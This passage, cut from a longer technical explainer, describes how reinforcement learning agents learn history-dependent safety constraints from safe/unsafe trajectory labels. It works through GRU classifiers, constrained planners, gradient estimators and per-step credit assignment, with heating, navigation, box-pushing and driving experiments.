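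Scaling and shifting move the average cost and the limit together, so the same policies satisfy the constraint on the average. Other ambiguities do affect which policies are allowed. Suppose the labelled data contain only three kinds of ride: one that stays in lane, one with 3 seconds on the paved shoulder, and one with 5 seconds on the grass verge. The first two are safe and the last is unsafe. A cost of 1 per second off the lane gives totals of 0, 3 and 5, and a limit of 4 reproduces the labels. A cost of 1 per second on the shoulder and 10 per second on the verge gives 0, 3 and 50, and the same limit also reproduces the labels. The labels therefore can't determine which cost is right, or whether to allow a policy that stays in lane on half of its rides and spends 5 seconds on the verge on the other half. That policy's average cost is 2.5 under the first cost, which is within the limit,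 and 25 under the second, which is far over it.

The required safe rate $d$ avoids this problem, because half of this policy's rides are unsafe whichever cost produced the labels. The labels measure that share directly, so a designer can choose $d$ without knowing the cost.

The exact value of $d$ also seems to matter little within a sensible range. Low, Gong and Kumar tried several values on four tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories each and a true cost limit of 25. With $d$ at 0.99 or 0.9, the average cost stayed below the limit on all four tasks. At 0.8 the cost slightly exceeded the limit on one task, and at 0.5 it exceeded the limit on every task, reaching 49 on the worst.

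The designer still has to decide what failure rate is tolerable, and lower rates take more test runs to verify. A policy that is safe on only 99% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure, so 300 safe runs support a claim of at least 99% safety with about 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 safe runs.

### Penalties and demonstrations

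Numerical penalties require the most precision from people. In the 2023 paper's box-pushing and driving experiments, the earlier method needed a score for each side effect, 5 if it was mild and 10 if it was severe. With these scores, the agent treats two mild side effects as exactly as bad as one severe one, a ratio few designers could defend. With severity categories, the designer only has to recognise which category a run belongs to and say how often each category is tolerable.

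Demonstrations don't require numerical labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse constrained reinforcement learning as inferring the implicit constraints that experts respect from records of their behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual setup, which assumes that the expert maximises a known reward under an unknown constraint. Under that assumption, if the expert passes up available reward, the learner can infer that the constraint forbade the behaviour needed to earn it.

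The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy to collect as much reward as the current guess at the constraint allows. It then revises the guess to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. If the policy takes a shortcut through a flower bed and the expert always walks around it, the revised constraint rules out the flower bed.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learned constraints this way and transferred them to agents with different bodies or rewards, but their constraints were Markovian. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) takes history into account by using a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to learn costs that depend on a patient's earlier states and treatments. It contrasts a set of expert trajectories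 with a set of violating ones, which is close to learning from safe and unsafe labels.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) instead searches for a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. In one task, an agent must always avoid red areas and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method found a formula that required the agent to stay at least 0.205 from red areas, and at least 0.267 from blue ones until it came within 0.081 of a green one. The true distances were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. When the learned constraints were moved to new environments, agents using Markovian constraints broke the true rule in more than 85% of runs on every task. Agents using ILCL's constraints broke it less often on every task, but they still did so in 63% of runs when inserting a peg into a tilted hole, in part because a lapse of a single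 step counts as a violation.

Demonstrations can reveal rules about history, but they are hard to provide. The demonstrator has to perform the task well, which Low and Kumar consider difficult when the dynamics are complex or unknown. A technician who can spot an overheated server room may not know how to run the heating at minimum cost. According to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), existing methods may also need many demonstrations. Demonstrators also have to be careful, because Cho and colleagues' search gives a score of zero to any formula that a demonstration violates, so one careless demonstration that breaks the true rule would eliminate it. Because good demonstrations contain no violations, the learner has to infer what is forbidden from what the expert didn't do, whereas an unsafe label marks a failure directly.

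### Comparing two runs

Comparisons are easier to give, since a person only has to watch two runs and choose the safer one. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run a total cost $\hat C(\tau)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ to

$$\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big).$$

If the first run's cost is 2 lower than the second's, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. But a ranking only compares runs, so the learner can't tell from it where acceptable driving ends. A person can rank two perfectly safe rides, or two crashes, without labeling either one safe or unsafe.

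Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore collect a safe or unsafe label for each run in addition to the comparisons. They treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the threshold. If that imaginary run has a learned cost of 0, the probability that a run $\tau$ is safe is $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$.

Even with the labels, the standard model can get the average cost wrong. One accident often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs, and a model that ranks every run correctly may still underestimate how bad the worst ones are. Because the limit applies to the average, the policy then takes too much risk. On six simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the standard model exceeded the true limit on five, with an average cost of 51 against a limit of 40 on one of them. Li and colleagues corrected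 this by raising the learned cost of unsafe runs by a margin, which brought the average below the limit on all six. Comparisons give only the order of the runs, so they use the labels to set the margin, adjusting it during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people label unsafe. A constraint on the share of safe runs would not need this correction, because it ignores how severe the unsafe runs are.

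People also compare runs for reasons other than safety, as when a passenger prefers a ride because it was faster. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that methods using demonstrations or comparisons usually require someone to separate the task from safety beforehand, while the preferences of real crowds mix several aims in unknown proportions. Labels can mix aims too if an annotator marks a slow ride as bad, although the annotator is at least asked only whether the ride was safe.

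### How reliably people label

There is little evidence on how reliably people label whole trajectories for safety. In experiments by Low and his co-authors, a program usually assigned the labels using a rule hidden from the learner. The exception is a small study by Low, Gong and Kumar in which one person marked whether a simulated animal fell over. With only one labeler, the study cannot show whether two people would agree, especially on a debatable judgment such as whether a vehicle left its lane. Li and colleagues assume that human feedback contains no errors, and acknowledge this as a limitation.

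Prefix labels allow a partial check for annotator mistakes. An annotator who marks a run as violated at step 20 and as fine at step 40 has either made a mistake or applied a rule that allows repairs. This check misses mistakes that are consistent within a run, and when violations are rare, such mistakes can account for a large share of the unsafe labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are unsafe and the annotator mislabels 5% of the safe runs and 5% of the unsafe ones. The annotator then correctly marks about 48 unsafe runs but also marks about 48 safe ones as unsafe, so half of the runs labelled unsafe are fine. The measured safe rate drops from 95% to about 90%, and a policy that meets a 95% requirement appears to fail it.

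## How does a classifier learn unsafe patterns, and how does a planner use it?

A neural network can learn an unsafe pattern from labelled runs by reading each run step by step and keeping a short record of what it has read so far. A planner can then use the network's predictions in place of a hand-written cost. Low and colleagues combined these two steps in 2023, in the paper that the heating example comes from. They assume the planner already has the reward and a model of how the rooms respond to warm air, so it only has to learn the safety rule from data.

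### A memory that counts hot steps

The network is a recurrent classifier that sorts runs into categories by the severity of their side effects. At each step, it combines the new state and action with the summary vector $h$ from the previous step to compute an updated $h$. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can process runs of any length. After the last step, it converts the final $h$ into a probability for each category.

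For the server-room rule, a summary of two numbers is enough. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the server room is above 21°C at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first number, $c_t$, is the length of the current hot streak, and the second, $m_t$, is the length of the longest streak so far. Both start at 0 and change as follows:

$$c_t = x_t\,(c_{t-1}+1), \qquad m_t = \max(m_{t-1},\, c_t).$$

A hot step adds 1 to the current streak, and a cool step resets it to 0.

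| Step | Reading | $x_t$ | Current streak $c_t$ | Longest streak $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6°C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.2°C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 21.3°C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 20.7°C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without $m_t$, no evidence of the violation would remain after the cool reading at the end. If the second reading were 20.8°C instead, the longest streak would be 1 and the run would be safe. The final value of $m_t$ also gives the severity category: up to 1 is no side effect, 2 or 3 is mild, and 4 or more is severe.

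Nobody gives the network this recurrence, so it has to learn something equivalent from the labels. Low and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent design that learns when to keep a piece of information and when to drop it. If $u_t$ is the state and action at step $t$, a GRU computes, apart from some constant terms,

$$z_t=\sigma(W_z u_t+U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t=\sigma(W_r u_t+U_r h_{t-1}),$$

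$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\big(W u_t+U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t .$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ contain the weights that training adjusts, $\sigma$ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new summary. Where the update gate $z_t$ is close to 0, the old entry stays, so the GRU can preserve $m_t$ once the worst streak is over. Where $z_t$ is close to 1, the proposal replaces the old entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old summary goes into the proposal, so a GRU can clear a streak by setting $r_t$ close to 0 after a cool reading. A GRU's entries always lie between −1 and 1, so it might store a streak of three as 0.3. It might also spread the count over many entries, so a person looking at $h$ might not find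 it.

### Learning from 200,000 runs

Low and colleagues used each task's rule to label the runs of a policy trained on reward alone. The classifier's cross-entropy loss on a labelled run is $-\ln \hat p_k(\tau)$, where $k$ is the correct category and $\hat p_k(\tau)$ is the probability the classifier gives it. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

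Low and colleagues trained the classifier on close to 200,000 labelled runs in the heating task and a robot navigation task, and it reached about 99% accuracy. Collecting that many temperature logs at one per day would take about 548 years. A simulator can produce the runs quickly, but a person labelling them at 30 seconds each would need nearly 1,700 hours. The experiments show that a GRU can learn these rules when labels are plentiful, but leave open how well it would do with a few hundred.

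Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the classifier makes. If it misses violations in 1% of all runs and makes no other mistakes, a policy that seems to break the rule in 5% of its runs actually breaks it in 6%. If only 0.1% of runs were allowed to break the rule, the same error rate would make the constraint meaningless. Low and colleagues report a single accuracy figure, without separate error rates for mild and severe side effects.

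*Safe Decision Making using Data-Driven Safety Model* (Low, 2023), the abstract of a talk about this work, describes learning the safety cost offline and then building the pretrained model into the planner. Because the two steps are separate, a designer who finds a new side effect can retrain the classifier without changing the state or the reward, though the planner still has to compute a new policy. A drawback is that the classifier learns from runs of a policy that ignored side effects, but then has to assess runs of a policy that tries to avoid them, which may look quite different.

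### One weight for each category

The planner looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward $J_R(\theta)$, while the predicted share of runs in each undesirable category $i$ stays at or below a tolerated share $\delta_i$:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat p_i(\tau)\big]\le \delta_i \quad\text{for every } i .$$

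The average of $\hat p_i(\tau)$ stands in for the true share, which the planner can't observe. Each category gets its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)-\sum_i \lambda_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat p_i(\tau)\big]-\delta_i\Big).$$

The multipliers rise and fall as in an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, except that the planner compares a predicted frequency with $\delta_i$ instead of an average cost with $b$. In the heating task, the multiplier started at 1, with a step size of 0.005. If the tolerated share is 5% and the policy breaks the rule in every run, one plain gradient step raises the multiplier by $0.005 \times 0.95 = 0.00475$.

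The planner improves the policy using the gradient of this objective with respect to $\theta$, which shows how a small change in each parameter affects the objective. For the reward part, Low and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The safety part is harder because the classifier gives one number for the whole run. When the total cost is a sum over steps, an algorithm can attribute to each action only the costs that come after it. Low and colleagues derived two ways to get a gradient from the classifier's single number.

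### Penalising every action

The first is the score-function estimator, which treats the classifier as a black box. Let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy produces run $\tau$. Since $\nabla_\theta P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p(\tau)] = \int \hat p(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

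The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probabilities of all its actions and all its transitions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the terms for the actions depend on $\theta$. The starting state and the physics therefore drop out of the gradient. Subtracting a constant from $\hat p(\tau)$ doesn't change the result either, because $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$ averages to zero. Low and colleagues subtract the tolerated share to make the estimate less noisy:

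$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(\tau)-\delta\big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The planner can estimate this from a batch of runs without a model of the environment. With $\delta = 0.05$, a run that the classifier gives a 0.99 probability of being unsafe gets a weight of 0.94, and the update makes every action in it less likely. A run with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of −0.04, and every action in it becomes slightly more likely. If a robot walks across a room, picks up a box and pushes it over a carpet, and the classifier gives the run a high probability of being unsafe, the update discourages the walk as much as the push.

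On average, this is harmless, because walking to the box also occurs in safe runs and its penalties and rewards cancel out over enough runs. But this can take a very large number of runs. Suppose a controller draws an air-flow setting $a$ from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted probability of a side effect is $0.5 + 0.1a$. Raising the mean slightly raises this probability by a tenth as much, so the true gradient is 0.1. With $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.47, and averaging over about 2,200 runs reduces that to 0.01. If each run contains another 99 settings with the same mean that have no effect on safety, it takes over 210,000 runs.

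Subtracting the average prediction, 0.5, instead of the tolerated share would cut the number of runs in the longer example to about 10,000. The tolerated share is a poor choice early in training, when most runs are unsafe and the average prediction is far above it. Some of the trouble Low and colleagues had with this estimator may therefore come from the constant they subtracted, but their experiments don't test an alternative.

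### Tracing a violation to its cause

The pathwise estimator uses the planner's knowledge of the environment. Low and colleagues call their version model-based gradient estimation. It starts by separating the randomness from the policy. The planner draws noise $\epsilon_t$ and $\xi_t$ from fixed distributions, and then computes each action and each next state from it:

$$a_t=\mu_\theta(s_t)+\sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\epsilon_t, \qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+g(s_t,a_t)\,\xi_{t+1}.$$

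Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and spread of the policy's actions, and $f$ and $g$ are the mean and spread of the next state. Once the noise is fixed, the whole run is a function of $\theta$, and so is the classifier's output. The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\xi}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\hat p\big(\tau(\theta,\epsilon,\xi)\big)\big].$$

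The chain rule gives the gradient for each run:

$$\frac{d\hat p}{d\theta}=\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial \hat p}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial \hat p}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}\right),$$

$$\frac{da_t}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

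The factor $\partial \hat p/\partial s_t$ measures how much the prediction would change if the state at step $t$ were slightly different. It is large at the steps that matter for safety and close to zero elsewhere. The other factors trace this effect back through the physics to the actions that led to that state. In the air-flow example, the prediction is a straight line, so every run gives an estimate of exactly 0.1 and one run is enough, with or without the 99 irrelevant settings. For curved functions, the estimate varies from run to run, but usually much less than the score-function estimate if the function is smooth.

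The recurrence for hot streaks can serve as a small classifier to show how this works. A yes-or-no variable such as $x_t$ has no useful gradient, so replace it with $\sigma(20(\text{temperature}-21))$, which is near 0 for the cool readings and near 1 for the hot ones. Let the predicted probability of a side effect be $\sigma(10(m-1.5))$, where $m$ is the longest streak at the end of the run. For the physics, suppose that one more unit of warm air at one step raises the next reading by 0.5°C, and that 80% of the extra heat remains after each further step. The run with readings of 20.6, 21.2, 21.3 and 20.7°C then has a predicted probability of 0.99, with these gradients:

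| Step | Reading | Gradient per °C at this step | Gradient per unit of warm air at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6°C | 0.0005 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 21.2°C | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 21.3°C | 0.008 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.7°C | 0 | 0 |

The last column holds the later air-flow settings fixed. Of the two hot readings, the one at step 2 is closer to the limit, so cooling the room slightly at that step is the easiest way to break the streak. The air flow at step 1 has the largest gradient, even though the room was still cool then, because it caused the hot reading at step 2. A gradient through the classifier and the physics identifies this cause, which a label on the whole run does not. The score-function estimator would give the actions at all four steps the same weight.

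However, an action's influence fades with time. If 80% of the extra heat remains after each step, only about 1% is left after 20 steps, so a violation much later would produce almost no gradient for the action that contributed to it.

In the grid-based tasks, a robot chooses between discrete actions, such as moving left or up, so the planner cannot differentiate with respect to them. Low and colleagues recommend the Gumbel-softmax trick for such cases. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each action's probability, then replaces the choice of the largest result with a smooth approximation. The planner can then compute how a small change in the probabilities would affect the run.

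### When the classifier is too certain

All the numbers in the table are small because the classifier is nearly certain. The gradient of $\sigma$ is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. A policy whose runs are all obviously unsafe therefore gets almost no information about how to improve. In the score-function estimator, by contrast, the weight $\hat p - \delta$ is largest for those runs.

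Low and colleagues recommend two precautions. The first is dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training (half of the units, in their experiments) and makes it less likely to give probabilities such as 0.9999. The second is to start the multiplier above zero, so that safety influences the policy before it settles into behaviour that the classifier rates as certainly unsafe. Both help the planner, but dropout can make the classifier less accurate, and a large initial multiplier can reduce useful exploration.

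Another option is to penalise the negative logarithm of the probability that a run is safe. The gradient of this penalty does not vanish as that probability approaches zero. But the average penalty would no longer equal the share of unsafe runs, so a limit such as 5% would not mean that at most 5% of runs can be unsafe.

### Box-pushing and driving

Low and colleagues first compared their planner with an earlier method on two tasks from Saisubramanian and colleagues, who used five 15×15 grids for each. In one task, an agent pushes a box to a goal, and pushing it over certain surfaces has a mild or severe side effect. In the other, a car drives to a goal at low or high speed. Driving fast through a puddle has a mild side effect, or a severe one if a pedestrian is nearby.

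A single state and action are enough to recognise these side effects, so Low and colleagues replaced the GRU with an ordinary network that classifies one step at a time. It reached close to 100% accuracy in box-pushing with about 1,700 labelled steps, and close to 99% in driving with about 3,500. The earlier method received 2,000 to 7,000 labelled steps in box-pushing and 4,000 to 7,000 in driving, and its results are averages over these amounts. A third, model-free method treated the classifier's outputs as costs and adjusted every action in a run.

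The table gives averages and standard deviations. The side-effect score adds 5 for each mild side effect and 10 for each severe one.

| Method | Box-pushing: reward | Box-pushing: side effects | Driving: reward | Driving: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | −30.43 ± 2.29 | 0.76 ± 3.40 | −26.59 ± 0.46 | 8.24 ± 8.75 |
| Model-free | −28.29 ± 1.92 | 59.00 ± 10.95 | −28.10 ± 0.98 | 5.10 ± 7.46 |
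| Pathwise | −26.80 ± 0.89 | 0.30 ± 0.72 | −25.78 ± 1.01 | 2.97 ± 6.61 |

The pathwise planner has the best average in every column. The clearest difference is from the model-free method in box-pushing, where that method's score of 59 is equivalent to about six severe side effects per run. Low and colleagues attribute this to the model-free method adjusting all actions, although only those during the push can do harm. In driving, the differences in side effects are smaller than the standard deviations and could be due to chance. The pathwise planner also missed its target in driving. The tasks allowed the agent to avoid every side effect, but the planner's average score of 2.97 is equivalent to a severe one in about three runs out of ten.

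Low and colleagues followed one box-pushing run through training. For the first 200 rounds, the robot had not discovered that it could move the box, so it earned little and did no damage. Once it learned to push the box, side effects became more frequent and the multiplier rose. After about 500 rounds, the robot was learning to earn reward while avoiding the harmful surfaces.

The results don't show how much of the advantage over the earlier method comes from the labels, because the planner changed too. Low and colleagues describe the earlier method's feedback as numerical scores. But in Saisubramanian and colleagues' account of this variant, called strict approval, a person only approves or disapproves each action, and the program gives every disapproved action the same fixed penalty. The earlier method's planner puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a permitted loss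 of reward allows, whereas the pathwise planner can trade task reward against side effects.

These grid tasks also don't test memory. The main text refers readers to the supplement for a version with non-Markovian side effects, but the attached supplement contains only training settings, one more learning curve for the heating task, and hardware and code details. The evidence on history-dependent safety therefore comes from the two tasks with continuous states.

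### The dirty zone and the server room

In the navigation task, the dirty zone lies between the robot's start and its goal, and at each step the robot gets more reward the closer it is to the goal. Two or three steps in the zone count as a mild side effect, and four or more as a severe one. In the heating task, reward is highest at about 21.75°C, which is above the server room's limit, so reward and safety conflict. In both tasks, at least 95% of runs had to be free of side effects. Low and colleagues trained each planner five times for 5,000 rounds, and at regular intervals used the true rule to evaluate it on 100 new runs.

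In the navigation task, PPO, trained on reward alone, earned the most reward but caused a side effect in almost every run. The pathwise planner almost always met the 95% requirement, with an average reward of about −95. The model-free planner earned less and never met the requirement. In the heating task, PPO always broke the rule, while most of the pathwise planner's five training runs ended with a safe policy. The model-free planner did not converge in any training run, so Low and colleagues left it out of the results.

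The gap between PPO and the pathwise planner is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only five training runs. The evidence that a policy meets the 95% safety level is weaker, because a policy that is safe in 90% of its runs has about a 6% chance of being safe in at least 95 out of 100. Since most, but not all, of the five training runs produced a safe policy, a designer who trains a heating controller once may end up with an unsafe one.

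No cost per step can express the server-room rule, as the four runs of hot and cool steps showed. The dirty-zone rule caps a total, so a cost of 1 for each step in the zone, with a limit of 1 for every run, expresses it exactly.

The policies also don't seem to use the freedom that a rule about history gives them, although both rules tolerate a single bad step. In the navigation run Low and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began entering the zone after about 150 rounds of training, and by about round 500 it had found a path around it. A designer who knew about the zone could have achieved this with a simple cost on entering it. Similarly, a controller that always keeps the server room below 21°C satisfies the heating rule. The paper doesn't compare its method with a cost on every bad step, so it doesn't show whether learning the exact rule earns any additional reward.

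The policy may be part of the reason, because unlike the classifier it has no memory and can't account for whether the robot has already used its one permitted step. The experiments do show that a planner can learn to follow a rule that nobody wrote into its model, which is what the heating system's designer needed.

### A smaller memory and fewer labels

Kumar also co-authored a related paper that year with Srivastava, Saisubramanian and others, *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. It labels whole runs by severity too, but replaces the recurrent network with a finite state controller. This is a small machine that moves between a handful of nodes as it reads a run, much like the counter for the server room, and gives a severity category at the end. Unlike a hand-made counter, it learns from the labels how to move between nodes. The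 learning algorithm alternates between estimating which nodes the controller passed through in each labelled run and adjusting the transition probabilities to fit those estimates.

The planner then adds the current node to the state. The enlarged problem is Markovian, so the planner can solve it as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each combination of node and state. The constraints limit how often each side effect occurs and how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the task alone. The resulting policy chooses actions based on both the node and the state, so it has the memory that Low and colleagues' policy lacks.

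Srivastava and colleagues tested this on versions of box-pushing and driving where history matters. Dirtying the rug is mild up to a quarter of its area and severe beyond that. The robot can wrap the box in a protective sheet before pushing it, for a penalty equal to that of five moves. In driving, splashing through puddles on more than a quarter of the route is mild if no pedestrians are nearby, and splashing pedestrians is severe.

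| Task | Labelled runs for training | Nodes | Accuracy on new runs | Severe side effects without learning | Severe side effects with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 75 | 8 | 91% | 95% of runs | None in 10,000 runs |
| Driving | 300 | 7 | 89% | Every run | None in 10,000 runs |

In box-pushing, this required letting the task's cost rise by 20%, because the planner found no solution at 15%. The result also shows that a classifier that is about 90% accurate can be good enough if the planner finds a policy that stays well away from the doubtful cases. For instance, wrapping the box prevents the damage no matter how the robot then crosses the rug.

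The earlier planner by Saisubramanian and colleagues still caused severe side effects in about 95% of box-pushing runs at the 20% allowance, even with a perfect model of the side effects. One reason is that it divides the permitted loss among the states. In a small example, wrapping the box would have used exactly the total allowance of 5, but each state received only 0.05, so the planner could never wrap it. This limitation is unrelated to labels, and it may also have worsened the earlier method's results in Low and colleagues' comparison.

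Srivastava and colleagues needed far fewer labels partly because someone had to translate each step into a few meaningful facts, such as "high speed" or "puddle with pedestrians", before the controller processed it. With those facts given, 75 runs can be enough to learn how they combine. But the designer of the heating system would have been unlikely to think of supplying "server room above 21°C". A GRU can work from raw temperatures, including those of rooms that nobody suspected. The controller also needs a finite set of states, so a designer would first have to divide the temperatures into bands.

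### Dependence on a model of the environment

In Low's doctoral dissertation, *From sparse feedback to sequential decision-making* (2025), one contribution is inferring constraints from trajectory labels when the dynamics are known, and another is extending this to unknown environments. Assuming known dynamics is reasonable for heating, because engineers have good equations for how air warms a room, but much less reasonable for traffic, where the next state depends on what pedestrians decide to do.

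The pathwise estimator requires equations that the planner can differentiate, not just a simulator that can produce runs, and those equations must correctly predict the effect of small changes. If the model underestimates how long the walls hold heat, for instance, the gradient understates how much the air flow several steps earlier contributed to a violation. The score-function estimator avoids this problem because it requires only runs, but it failed on both continuous tasks. An agent without a model therefore needs another way to find the steps that led to a violation, and Low and Kumar later built one into the safety model itself.

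## How is one label divided among the steps of a trajectory?

A safety label covers a whole run, but most reinforcement learning algorithms need a number after every step. They train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much cost is still to come if the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Each training update moves this prediction, $Q(s_t,a_t)$, towards

$$c_t + Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

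which is the cost of the current step plus the prediction for the next one. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a low predicted cost. If nobody supplies $c_t$, the critic has nothing to learn from.

A designer could set the cost to 1 on the last step of an unsafe run and to 0 everywhere else. The totals would be correct, but the critic would have to carry this number back through the whole run. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates this kind of learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay of the reward. Averaging the outcomes of complete runs avoids that problem, but the averages are very noisy. The last state of a heating run also doesn't show whether the servers overheated in the morning. It is therefore better for the safety model to produce a number for each step.

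### A product of step probabilities

Low and Kumar's safety model reads a run with a GRU, like the 2023 classifier. Instead of giving one verdict after the last step, it gives a probability at every step, based on the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the summary vector $h_t$ of everything before. The predicted probability that the whole run is safe is the product

$$\hat P(\Psi(\tau)=1)=\prod_{t}\hat P(\psi_t=1\mid s_t,h_t,a_t),$$

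where $\psi_t=1$ means that step $t$ is safe.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities fits the definition of safety in which one unsafe segment makes the whole run unsafe. A single step with a probability of 0.01 keeps the product at or below 0.01. In a safe run, every step's probability has to be very close to 1, since 48 steps at 0.99 give a product of only 0.62. In the server room example, a good model would assign almost 1 to a hot step that follows a cool one and almost 0 to a hot step that follows another hot one. It can distinguish these cases by using the summary vector.

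Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are conditionally independent. Given the state, action and summary vector for two steps, knowing whether one is safe must not help predict whether the other is. This assumption fails when the same uncertainty affects several steps. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a carpet being washable, and a robot takes ten steps across it. Either all ten steps are harmless or none is, so the probability that all are harmless should be 0.9, but multiplying ten factors of 0.9 gives 0.35. The summary vector allows the model to avoid this error, because it can give the first step on the carpet a probability of 0.9 and the other nine a probability of 1.

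The model never receives a label for a single step. Let $P$ be the product of the step probabilities and $\ell_t$ the logarithm of the probability at step $t$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_t \ell_t$ for a safe run and $-\ln(1-P)$ for an unsafe one. Its derivative with respect to every $\ell_t$ is $-1$ for a safe run and $P/(1-P)$ for an unsafe one. One label therefore pushes every $\ell_t$ in a run equally in the same direction, and only differences between runs can reveal the harmful step. A safe label on HCHC raises the probability for a hot step after a cool one. An unsafe label on CCHH lowers it, along with the probabilities for the run's other steps. Over many runs, safe labels raise the probability for every kind of step except a hot step after a hot one.

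Low and Kumar trained the model on about 400,000 runs per task, plus shorter segments cut from them. One of their rules limited a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps. The model classified 97–99% of the data correctly, but this accuracy was measured on labelled runs and segments, so it doesn't show whether the model assigned low probabilities to the right steps.

### Credit as a ratio

Low, Gong and Kumar avoid the independence assumption in TraCeS. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that a run has not yet violated the rule by the end of step $t$, and let $p_{-1}=1$. The credit of step $t$ is the ratio

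$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t=\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}} .$$

When the credits of a run are multiplied, every term except the last cancels:

$$\frac{p_0}{1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_1}\cdots\frac{p_{T-1}}{p_{T-2}}=p_{T-1}.$$

This holds for any sequence of nonzero probabilities, however the steps depend on each other. Under monotone violation, the ratio is the probability that the run is still safe after step $t$, given that it was safe before that step. Actuaries calculate a person's chance of reaching age 80 the same way, by multiplying the chances of surviving each year.

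The surrogate cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its credit, $\tilde C_t=-\ln \hat P^{\Delta}_t$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is the form that a constrained Markov decision process requires. Here is a run of five steps:

| Step | Credit | Probability of still being safe | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
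| 4 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The run has a probability of about 0.28 of being safe, and its surrogate costs add up to 1.27. Step 4 accounts for 94% of that total, so an agent that tries to lower it will mainly learn to avoid what happened at that step. If the required safe rate is 0.9, the limit on the average total is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$, and this run's total is about twelve times that limit.

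A harmful step can still have a credit near 1. Step 5 may be just as bad as step 4, but by then the run has probably failed already, so little safe probability is left to lose. The surrogate cost therefore gives an agent little reason to limit the damage after a violation.

### Inside the estimator

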